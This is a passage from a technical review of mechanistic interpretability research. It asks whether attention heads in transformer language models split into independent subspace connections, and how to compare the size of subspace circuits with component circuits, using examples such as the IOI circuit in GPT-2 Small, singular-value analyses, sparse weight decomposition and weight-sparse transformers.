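They first asked whether these directions relate to any general property of words. In ten models, from BERT-Base to OLMo 3-32B, they put 800 words into 150 questions and measured how far each word moved the model's answers from the average over all words. Specific words, such as the names of famous people, moved the answers more than vague ones. In Meta's Llama 3.2-1B, which has 512 heads, the words that moved answers more also tended to lie further along the strongest key and value directions. This suggests that the directions help select informative tokens as sources. Because the result is an average over heads, it doesn't show how many functions each head has.

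In the second part of the study, Cho and colleagues took the three strongest directions for queries, keys, values and outputs in every head of Llama 3.2-1B. They counted both signs of each direction, which gave 12,288 candidate features. An automated system wrote a description of each feature from the 16 passages that activated it most, then used the description to pick out 8 activating passages from a set of 28.

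In head 25 of layer 11, the system described two apparently unrelated attention rules. One matches words about festivals with months, holidays and seasonal events. The other matches phrases such as "from [place]" with "Inc", file extensions and abbreviations such as "NY". The descriptions of the first rule scored 0.96 and 1.00 out of 1, and those of the second scored 0.85 and 0.67. The two strongest value directions both concern holidays, one Christmas and the other Halloween.

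Automated systems can produce plausible descriptions even of random directions, so Cho and colleagues do not treat high scores as proof. Many of their directions scored zero. Their stronger evidence comes from an intervention. When they set the singular value of the holiday rule to zero, a later "pumpkin" no longer attended to "Halloween" as it had before. They show this for selected examples and do not report whether the rule about places still worked. This head is therefore a good candidate for one that carries two attention rules, but the experiment tested only one of them.

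Looking at only the three strongest directions can also miss important functions. In head 9.6, direction 28 had the highest mask value, and S-inhibition head 7.9 sends its position signal along a direction that ranks seventh.

### The same head in different contexts

Researchers can also look for a head's several functions without dividing its weights, by comparing what it does in different texts. Successor heads, cited by He and colleagues, turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but they also complete acronyms, copy tokens and favour larger numbers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that one head of a four-layer transformer had several functions depending on the context. Disabling such a head damages all its functions at once, so it does not isolate any one of them. In a milder example, head 1.1 of the Goodfire model mostly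 attends to the previous token but makes boundary tokens attend to themselves.

A head can also have a routine role on generic text and a specialised one in certain prompts. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* predicts what each head does from its average behaviour, then examines where the prediction fails. In Gemma-2-2B, the heads that carry information about which task a prompt demonstrates are among the most predictable on generic text, so studying them only on such text would probably miss their role in task prompts.

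But a head with varied outputs may still have a single function. Another head in that study adds words such as "minimum" and "whopping" in a passage about tickets at "$1,000 a head", and "whatsoever" near "little, if any". The study suggests that the head's one abstract job is to supply a word of quantity or degree that fits the phrase.

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports heads in EuroLLM, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 that matter for several relations between words, translation directions and linguistic phenomena. Each of these heads could carry several connections, but the paper favours a simpler explanation, that each head writes a common component that helps with all the tasks. If so, a subspace circuit would need only one connection for each such head.

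*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026), the broadest recent survey, found almost no specialised heads in Mistral-7B. Oskin recorded where all 1,024 heads attended in 100 extracts from novels, each 2,048 tokens long, and sorted the attention into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier occurrence of the current one. After excluding tokens that merely absorb unused attention, the most common operation accounted for only 23% of the median head's attention. Only one head devoted nearly all its attention to a single operation, and 1,005 were diffuse.

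Oskin concludes that "every head runs several operations at once". This is true of the operations as defined, but most of the definitions depend on the distance to the attended token. A head that attended to the subject of a sentence at any distance would count as diffuse even though it had one function. The result also depends on the categories, since the number of nearly pure heads rose from 1 to 191 when Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families. The survey is strong evidence that heads spread their attention widely, but Oskin did not examine what the heads copied.

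### One attention pattern for every connection

Even a head with several real connections cannot route them separately. At each position, it has one set of attention weights, and all its OV directions use that set. Moving the sum over positions inside the formula for the head's output makes this visible:

$$h(x)_i=\sum_k\sigma_k\,u_k\,v_k^{\top}\bar x_i,\qquad \bar x_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,x_j$$

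The head first takes a weighted average, $\bar x_i$, of the vectors at the positions it attends to, and every connection reads from that average. If a head gives 70% of its attention to one token and 30% to another, all its connections receive the same 70:30 mixture. The head cannot take a name from the first token and a position from the second unless the tokens themselves differ in what they contain.

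Such differences can make the connections look more independent than they are. Suppose the first token contains only information of type $a$, and the second only information of type $b$. The head then moves $a$ from one token and $b$ from the other, with strengths of 0.7 and 0.3. If the first token's attention score rises by 1, its share of the attention becomes

$$\frac{0.7e}{0.7e+0.3}\approx0.86$$

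and the second token's share falls to 0.14. The transfer of $b$ has lost more than half its strength, although nothing about $b$ or the second token has changed. Two heads would not have this problem, because each has its own softmax.

The limit matters less when the information comes from one token. The S-inhibition heads can read both the repeated name and its position from the second "John", so one attention pattern is enough. The limit also matters less when a head uses different connections at different positions, because each position has its own attention weights.

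A related limit is that no QK direction in a head has a special relation to any particular OV direction. When the rule about places in Llama's head 11.25 makes a token attend to "NY", the head applies its whole OV matrix to "NY", including the directions for Christmas and Halloween. Those directions contribute little if "NY" contains nothing about holidays. Which OV directions contribute therefore depends partly on what the tokens contain, so the weights alone don't fully determine the routing in a subspace circuit.

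The one-direction units that He and colleagues trained to replace attention layers have the same limit, because groups of them share query and key weights. Units in a group often had related but distinct functions, and in some groups their functions had no clear relation. He and colleagues accept that the shared weights raise doubts about whether each unit can be understood independently.

The shared attention pattern weakens but does not refute the claim that subspace circuits are more fine-grained. Splitting a head into connections still gives a finer account of what information the head moves, as long as the circuit also records which connections share a head.

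### Functions that are not orthogonal

All the singular directions on one side of a matrix are perpendicular to one another, while the functions of a head need not be. A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a head detects two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, which are vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees. It writes $o_1$ when it finds the first and $o_2$ when it finds the second, and these two outputs are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Its OV matrix is

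$$W=o_1f_1^{\top}+o_2f_2^{\top}$$

SVD does not recover the two functions, because each singular direction mixes them equally. The first direction reads $f_1+f_2$ and writes $o_1+o_2$, with a strength of 1.22. The second reads $f_1-f_2$ and writes $o_1-o_2$, with a strength of 0.71.

Because the two features overlap, this head responds to $f_1$ with $o_1+0.5\,o_2$. Deleting the first singular direction reduces this response to $0.25\,o_1-0.25\,o_2$, and the response to $f_2$ changes in the corresponding way. The deletion damages both functions, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that they are a single function.

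The opposite error is to split one function into several directions. Head 9.1 appears to be an example in the task about years. Five of its QK directions with a mask of 1.00 each give their highest score to the last two digits of the first year in 73% to 100% of prompts. Ahmad and colleagues describe these directions as redundant. A sixth direction does the same in 91% of prompts but has a mask close to zero, perhaps because the other five make it unnecessary. Listing each direction as a separate connection would recreate within one head the repetition that subspace circuits are meant to remove.

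Franco and colleagues found some evidence that singular directions are not arbitrary. In Pythia-160M, between one and four directions were typically enough to explain why an IOI head attended to a token. When they rotated the directions at random but kept the singular values, the contributions were no longer concentrated in a few directions. This suggests that the real directions fit the model's activations better than random ones, though non-perpendicular directions might fit better still.

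Their theory also shows when the match should fail. In a simplified setting with one pair of features to detect, training does not necessarily align a head with the query feature $x_1$ itself. It produces a singular direction proportional to

$$\left(XX^{\top}\right)^{-1}x_1$$

where the columns of $X$ are all the features that can occur at the attending token. Unless those features point evenly in all directions, the singular direction tilts away from features that could cause confusion. In a toy model with features about as uneven as those that sparse autoencoders find in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between features and singular directions stayed above 0.75. That is a close relation, but 0.75 corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees.

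Sometimes the head itself mixes functions. Franco and colleagues gave a five-dimensional toy head up to ten pairs of features to detect. The most important pairs got separate directions, while the least important ones all shared the head's weakest direction. The head could not distinguish those pairs and could match a query feature from one with a key feature from another. No choice of directions would separate them, because the head's weights combine them.

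The way Ahmad and colleagues handle biases adds another arbitrary choice. They append the number 1 to each vector, but they could append 10 and divide the biases by 10. This would leave every output the same but could change the singular directions. A proposed function that depends on the choice of constant is not a fact about the model.

### What would show that two connections are independent?

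Deleting one OV direction and finding the other's output unchanged proves nothing. With the attention weights held fixed, a head's output is a sum, so this happens for any way of dividing the matrix, including a meaningless one. The test has to concern behaviour. For two proposed OV connections in one head, a convincing experiment would do the following:

1. Find a behaviour that should depend on each connection, and texts in which the head contributes to both.
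2. Hold the attention weights fixed and delete each connection in turn. Each deletion should damage its own behaviour and leave the other intact.
3. Replace the activity along each connection with its value from another text. The model should respond as if only that piece of information had changed.
4. Repeat the deletions after rotating the two directions by 45 degrees within the plane they span. Each deletion should now damage both behaviours. If the results are the same as before, the original directions were not special.

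When a head carries two attention rules, a researcher cannot test them with the attention weights held fixed, because the rules work by changing those weights. The researcher would instead delete each rule in turn and measure the effect on texts where only the other rule applies, so that the two do not compete in the softmax.

The studies of single heads ran parts of this experiment.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Effect on the proposed function | Effect on another function of the same head |
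|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues, head 9.6 | No single direction | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ahmad and colleagues, pronouns | Gender directions of several heads together | Many "he" answers became "she" | Not reported |
| Cho and colleagues, head 11.25 | The QK rule about holidays | Attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween" weakened | Not reported |
| Merullo and colleagues, S-inhibition heads | Single OV directions | Attention to the two names changed | Not tested for the repeated name |

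The experiments by Merullo and colleagues come closest to the full test, because they also tested other directions in the same heads, but they did not look for one that carries the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads remain the best place to run it, since the 2022 experiments already separated the two messages in the heads' combined output. If deleting one direction in head 8.6 removed only the position and deleting another removed only the name, that head would be a clear case of splitting. If each message came from different heads, a component circuit that labelled the four heads separately would be fine-grained enough.

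## Counting the parts of each kind of circuit

Heads in trained models share some connections and appear to split others, so a subspace circuit could be shorter or longer than a component circuit. No published study seems to compare the two on the same task. Huang and Hahn left subspace circuits to future work, and no later study appears to have built one from their partitions. The closest evidence comes from counting the parts of known circuits and from experiments with other units smaller than a head.

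### Nodes, edges, dimensions and bits

A circuit's size depends heavily on what you count. The 2022 IOI circuit has 26 heads, but *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) draws it with 1,041 edges. That version includes the MLPs, gives each head separate query, key and value inputs, and links every head in one group to every head in the next. The count varies even for the tiny transformer in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), which has 15 edges, or 23 if query and key computations count as nodes.

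Counting edges is especially misleading for subspaces because an edge between larger subspaces has more entries. A connection between two 32-dimensional subspaces is a matrix with 1,024 entries, while one between two 128-dimensional subspaces has 16,384. Merging subspaces therefore reduces the number of edges without making the circuit simpler. In the extreme case, a single subspace with all 768 dimensions gives the smallest possible graph, with one connection per layer, but that graph explains nothing.

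We can compare all these quantities by measuring them in bits. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) defines the description length of an explanation as the number of bits needed to transmit it, and looks for the shortest explanation whose error stays below a fixed bound. For a sparse autoencoder, the description must include both the active features for each input and the dictionary of feature directions.

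A subspace circuit also needs a dictionary, namely the partition. Rotations within a subspace make no difference, so dividing a stream of width $d$ into subspaces of sizes $d_i$ takes

$$\frac12\Big(d^2-\sum_i d_i^2\Big)$$

numbers. For the 11 subspaces after layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, this comes to 261,120 numbers, or about 2.1 million bits at eight bits each. A component circuit has no such cost, because the architecture already defines the heads. The partition is worth its cost only if it serves many behaviours, as Huang and Hahn intend.

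### Holding the task, the inputs and the faithfulness fixed

The sizes of two circuits can be compared only if both explain the same behaviour on the same inputs equally well. Even then, a task has no single circuit to measure. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports two IOI circuits for GPT-2 Small, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, from a search that penalised the reuse of edges. Both circuits gave the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them.

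How edges are removed also affects the count. ACDC, the algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, discards edges whose removal barely changes the output. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, with the same threshold, ACDC kept an average of 353 edges when the discarded edges carried values from an altered sentence and 2,195 when they carried zeros.

A very small circuit may not show how the model normally works. The smallest one in that paper has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. With every other edge set to zero, the circuit picks the right name 86.7% of the time. Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. Without its usual query and key inputs, the head should attend about equally to every token,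 so it would lower the score of "John" twice and that of "Mary" once. If so, the three edges solve the task by counting names, unlike the 26-head circuit.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that many studies report a circuit as a list of particular edges but test it with every outgoing edge of the listed components intact. The tested circuit can therefore be much larger than the reported one. In the paper's experiments, keeping all the outgoing edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the listed edges.

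Which circuit counts as smallest can depend on the definition of "minimal", and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives four. In one example, removing any single part of a three-part circuit makes it unfaithful, but removing two particular parts together leaves it faithful. A search that removes one part at a time would stop at three parts and miss the faithful one-part circuit.

The counts for IOI in GPT-2 Small vary widely in the table. The accuracy figures and the logit figure measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the circuits.

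| Circuit | Edges | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 26-head circuit with MLPs and separate query, key and value inputs | 1,041 | Lead of 3.24 logits, against 4.11 for the model |
| Two circuits with little overlap | 1,158 and 1,289 | 100% accuracy each |
| ACDC, values from an altered sentence | 353 on average | 91% accuracy |
| ACDC, zeros | 2,195 on average | 88% accuracy |
| Smallest circuit | 3 | 87% accuracy |

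### Seven classes as the baseline

Sorting the 26 IOI heads into seven classes removes much of the repetition without reference to subspaces. The classes have six links among themselves and three to the output. If every head in a class connects to every head in the next, those nine links represent 101 links between individual heads or from heads to the output.

The graph of classes takes fewer bits to describe even if we also record which class each head belongs to. Suppose we use one bit per pair of nodes to record whether they are linked. A graph of 26 heads has 325 pairs, so it takes 325 bits. A graph of seven classes takes 21 bits, and recording the class of each head adds $26\times\log_2 7\approx73$, for a total of 94.

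To have fewer parts, a subspace circuit therefore needs fewer than seven connections, the number of classes, rather than fewer than 26, the number of heads. By the earlier formula for the number of connections, 26 heads yield fewer than seven connections only if the average number of heads per connection is more than 3.7 times the average number of connections per head. If the partition's 2.1 million bits count towards the total, they add about 2,100 bits per behaviour even when spread over a thousand behaviours, which is over twenty times the 94 bits for the class graph. This comparison is harsh on subspace circuits, because the partition also specifies which directions carry each message, information that the class graph leaves out.

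We can estimate how much subspaces might shorten a description of the IOI circuit by describing each class of heads with two statements, a rule for where the heads attend and the message they move. This assumes that each message has its own subspace, which is only partly true of Huang and Hahn's partitions.

| Part of the circuit | By class | By subspace | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
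| Previous-token heads | 2 | 2 | None |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | 4 | 3 | Two rules, but both classes send the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 2 | 3 | One rule, but two messages |
| Name movers, negative name movers and backups | 6 | 2 | One rule and one message |
| Total | 14 | 10 | |

Most of the reduction comes from the last group, but part of it comes from leaving out two facts: the negative name movers write with the opposite sign, and the backups act mainly when the name movers fail. Including these facts brings the total to 12. A careful author could also shorten the list of classes by writing "same rule as the name movers" where it applies. Subspaces would add a way to check that the rule is the same.

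### When merging outweighs splitting

Whether a list of subspaces has fewer entries than a list of classes depends on how heads combine their connections. A class here is all the heads that perform exactly the same set of connections. The table compares the number of entries in each kind of list for four invented models.

| Model | Heads | Classes | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four heads all perform the same two connections | 4 | 1 | 2 |
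| Four heads share one connection, and each has another of its own | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Seven classes perform three connections each, with none in common | 26 | 7 | 21 |
| Seven heads perform every possible combination of three connections | 7 | 7 | 3 |

Connections between subspaces give the shortest list of parts only in the last model, where a few connections recur in many combinations. Three connections can produce up to seven kinds of head, and ten can produce over a thousand. In the first model, merging by subspace shortens the list of heads but not the list of classes. In the second, splitting makes the list of connections longer than either the list of heads or the list of classes. In the third, the list of connections is shorter than the list of heads but three times as long as the list of classes.

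The answer for a trained model therefore depends less on how often heads share connections than on whether they combine those connections in many different ways. The mixed heads in *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* fit the favourable case, but they come from small models trained on artificial sequences. The IOI heads look more like the first model, since several heads in each class do much the same thing. Nobody seems to have counted these combinations across all the heads of a language model.

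### Parameter subcomponents against transcoders

Researchers have compared the sizes of other descriptions that don't follow the model's division into architectural parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares parameter subcomponents with transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce the outputs of MLPs using features that are mostly inactive. A per-layer transcoder reproduces the output of one MLP, while a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several layers. The researchers replaced all four of their model's MLPs at once and measured how much its loss rose.

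They used three measures of sparsity, because no single one treats the methods equally:

- active units per weight matrix or transcoder
- active units needed to reconstruct one MLP's output, which allows for VPD's use of two matrices per MLP and for features that write to several layers
- active parameters in total

At a given sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did on all three measures. But the researchers had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to preserve each layer's activity. When they trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, VPD no longer led consistently. It still performed more evenly across objectives, while the transcoders overfitted to their training objective.

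VPD has a clearer advantage in the size of its dictionary. A transcoder with more features available tends to split a broad feature into several narrow ones. In the extreme, every training example could have its own feature, and each explanation would have only one part but explain nothing beyond that example. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, VPD consistently used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them. In the transcoders, the number of features used grew almost in proportion to capacity.

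VPD's training discourages splitting a mechanism into many pieces, because it uses random masks that turn pieces marked as unnecessary partly back on. If VPD divided one mechanism into ten narrow copies and marked only one as necessary for each text, the masks would partly restore the other nine, and the combined output would be too large. A similar test could stop a subspace method from reporting connections that don't exist, since it checks whether the parts left out of an explanation are irrelevant.

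The choice of baseline can also make one kind of circuit look better than another. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neuron circuits that are as sparse and faithful as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because researchers measured the MLP's output instead of its individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined 13 published transcoders and found that in late layers, over half of the feature activity came from features closely aligned with single neurons. Transcoders reconstructed activations better, but a pruned set of neurons was more faithful to the original model. Beating a poorly chosen component circuit would likewise be weak evidence that a subspace circuit is better.

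### Sparse weight decomposition

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, controlled for faithfulness more strictly. Their method, SWD, approximates a weight matrix by the product of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero:

$$W\approx AB,\qquad C_{\text{edge}}(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\left(\lVert A_{:,i}\rVert_0+\lVert B_{i,:}\rVert_0\right)$$

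Each unit $i$ reads through one column of $A$ and writes through one row of $B$. The size of a circuit $S$ is the number of nonzero entries, written $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$, in its units' columns and rows.

Yan and colleagues replaced the output matrix of one MLP in GPT-2 Small and extracted circuits for four tasks: IOI, completing years, choosing pronouns and completing code documentation. They compared methods only if the modified models' losses differed by at most 0.001 before pruning. For each circuit, they measured how much of the task score remained when they froze all other units at their average activity, and how much disappeared when they froze the circuit's units instead.

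On all four tasks, SWD reached the same scores with considerably fewer edges than a transcoder or a variant of VPD trained to reproduce the matrix's output. The original VPD was left out because it could not match the required loss. The results were similar in Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters. A sparser setting of SWD reproduced GPT-2 slightly less well but gave even smaller circuits, so allowing more error can make an explanation look simpler.

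In a control experiment, SVD needed more edges than SWD for the same task performance, even though SVD reproduces the matrix exactly. Each singular direction reads from up to 3,072 neurons and writes to up to 768 entries of the stream, so a single unit can have 3,840 edges. A random exact factorisation also needed more edges than SWD. Describing a matrix with rank-one pieces is therefore not enough to give a circuit few edges.

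However, this measure is unfavourable to subspaces because it counts connections to single entries of the residual stream. Rotating the stream and the weights together would not change the model's behaviour, but it would turn many of SWD's zeros into nonzero entries and increase its edge count. A subspace connection would stay the same apart from its coordinates. The result shows that SWD's units are compact in GPT-2's own coordinates, but it does not show that they are the simplest in every sense.

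Replacing the whole model is harder because the errors accumulate. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, 26.8 million, reached about the same loss, 3.45, but SWD used less than 1% as much training text. However, a fine-tuned replacement is more than a rewriting of the original weights, so a small circuit inside it is weaker evidence about GPT-2 itself.

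### Models trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed how the model is trained rather than how it is described. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15. The nodes of these circuits are single neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to single entries of the residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

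The circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many edges as those of ordinary models with the same loss on general code. One of them closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
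3. The head copies the type of mark as its value, and the model predicts the matching one.

A component circuit for the same behaviour would contain only one MLP and one head. The finer circuit has more parts but is a more complete explanation, because each edge is a single number and nothing inside the parts remains unexplained. Although the component circuit is smaller by node count, the finer circuit is probably smaller when measured by how much one must know to predict the model's behaviour.

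The model uses another circuit to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over the text and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long list should lower the average, and the full model did fail on longer lists. A graph that named only the two heads would not have led them to this test.

These results do not show that the circuits of ordinary models can be described as briefly. The training changed the weights, so it may have removed redundancy from the model as well as from its explanation. Describing a whole sparse model also takes many bits. Gao and colleagues estimate that recording which weights are nonzero takes about $L_0\log N$ bits, where $L_0$ is the number of nonzero weights and $N$ the total. Making a model ten times larger with the same $L_0$ therefore adds about 3.3 bits per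 nonzero weight, even if its circuits shrink.

### Do circuits stay the same across inputs?

A circuit that covers one sentence can be much smaller than one that covers a whole task. Li and Subramani tested six tasks. They took the top 10% of units for each example as that example's circuit, and counted a unit as part of the task's circuit if at least half of the examples used it. For heads and whole MLPs, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit with one extraction method and 78.4% with the other. For single neurons, the figures were 3.9% and 4.5%. A list of all the neurons that a task ever uses would therefore be much longer than the list for one example.

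The components in a circuit depended more on the extraction method than on the task. For one task, the two methods' component circuits shared only 23% of the components found in either, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. In a preliminary test, features from sparse autoencoders, a possible compromise between components and neurons, did not give circuits that were both consistent and specific.

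Circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from an earlier sequence, and only the frequency of the tokens in the training data varied. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges found for only one frequency range also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between rare and common tokens also did not disturb the copying.

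The tests can detect real differences. When the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, the circuits differed in function as well as structure. So the variation in the copying circuits probably comes from the search, which has to choose among interchangeable edges.

Bayat Makou and colleagues unified their circuits with a shared core of ordinary components, without needing subspaces. They also did not look at features inside the components, where differences between rare and common tokens could remain. Both points weaken the apparent case for a description that ignores which edges carry a computation.

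### Would subspaces unify the variants?

The IOI circuits in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* do differ inside the components. The method, ACC++, traces one sentence at a time and removes signals until a head no longer attends strongly to its target. Each node in a trace is a component at a particular token, and each edge is a signal, usually along one singular direction. Traces for GPT-2 Small average 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 nodes and 639 edges for an earlier version of the method.

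GPT-2's circuits fell into two families, depending on whether the correct name came first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, the families depended on the sentence's wording instead. GPT-2's two families shared many heads, but the signals that reached name mover 9.9 differed so much between them that their cosine similarity was negative. When the correct name came second, four heads each marked it as the second item of a pair, and head 9.9 used that mark to find it. When the correct name came first, head 9.9 used more general cues about parallel structure.

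A subspace circuit would shorten this account in one place, where four edges with the same mark could become one connection, but it might lengthen the account elsewhere. In a separate test on IOI sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, the multilingual model mGPT used shared components but often language-specific signals. A graph of signals would therefore show partly different circuits for the four languages, where a graph of components would show only one.

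Subspaces could still unify the variants if the different signals are values of one variable. For example, Merullo and colleagues found two position signals in the S-inhibition heads that point in opposite directions along one line. Their similarity is negative, but they would make a single connection. The two families of IOI circuits, or the variants in four languages, might merge in the same way, but no one appears to have tested this.

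Some evidence already suggests that the merger would be incomplete. The families were found by comparing which edges and singular directions each circuit uses, ignoring sign. A difference in sign alone could not have separated the two families, so they must also differ in their edges or directions. A direct test would assign every signal to a subspace of a fixed partition and group the circuits again. If the families disappeared with this partition but not with a random one of the same sizes, subspaces would have removed a real repetition.

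### An extra step is not a duplicate

Some apparent waste in a model would remain however its parts were relabelled. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, trained three transformers to follow a chain of associations. Given the pairs "C D", "B C" and "A B" and then the query "A", a model had to find B, C and D in that order. Each transformer had 12 layers with one head per layer, and most of the heads did nothing useful.

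All three models solved the task with four heads, although three would have been enough. Each circuit started with a head that linked the two members of each pair, but the circuits were otherwise very different. In one model, the heads in layers 7 and 11 split work that a single head could have done.

Those two heads perform successive parts of a longer route rather than duplicating each other, so a subspace circuit would still need an entry for each. A three-step description would be shorter, but it would describe a more efficient algorithm than the one the model learned.

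Muşat also trained a deeper model, with 24 layers and a chain one step longer, and found several paths between the same positions. Describing that circuit in terms of subspaces might take fewer parts if the paths carry the same information into the same subspace. Attention maps alone cannot show whether they do, because they show where information comes from but not which directions it occupies.
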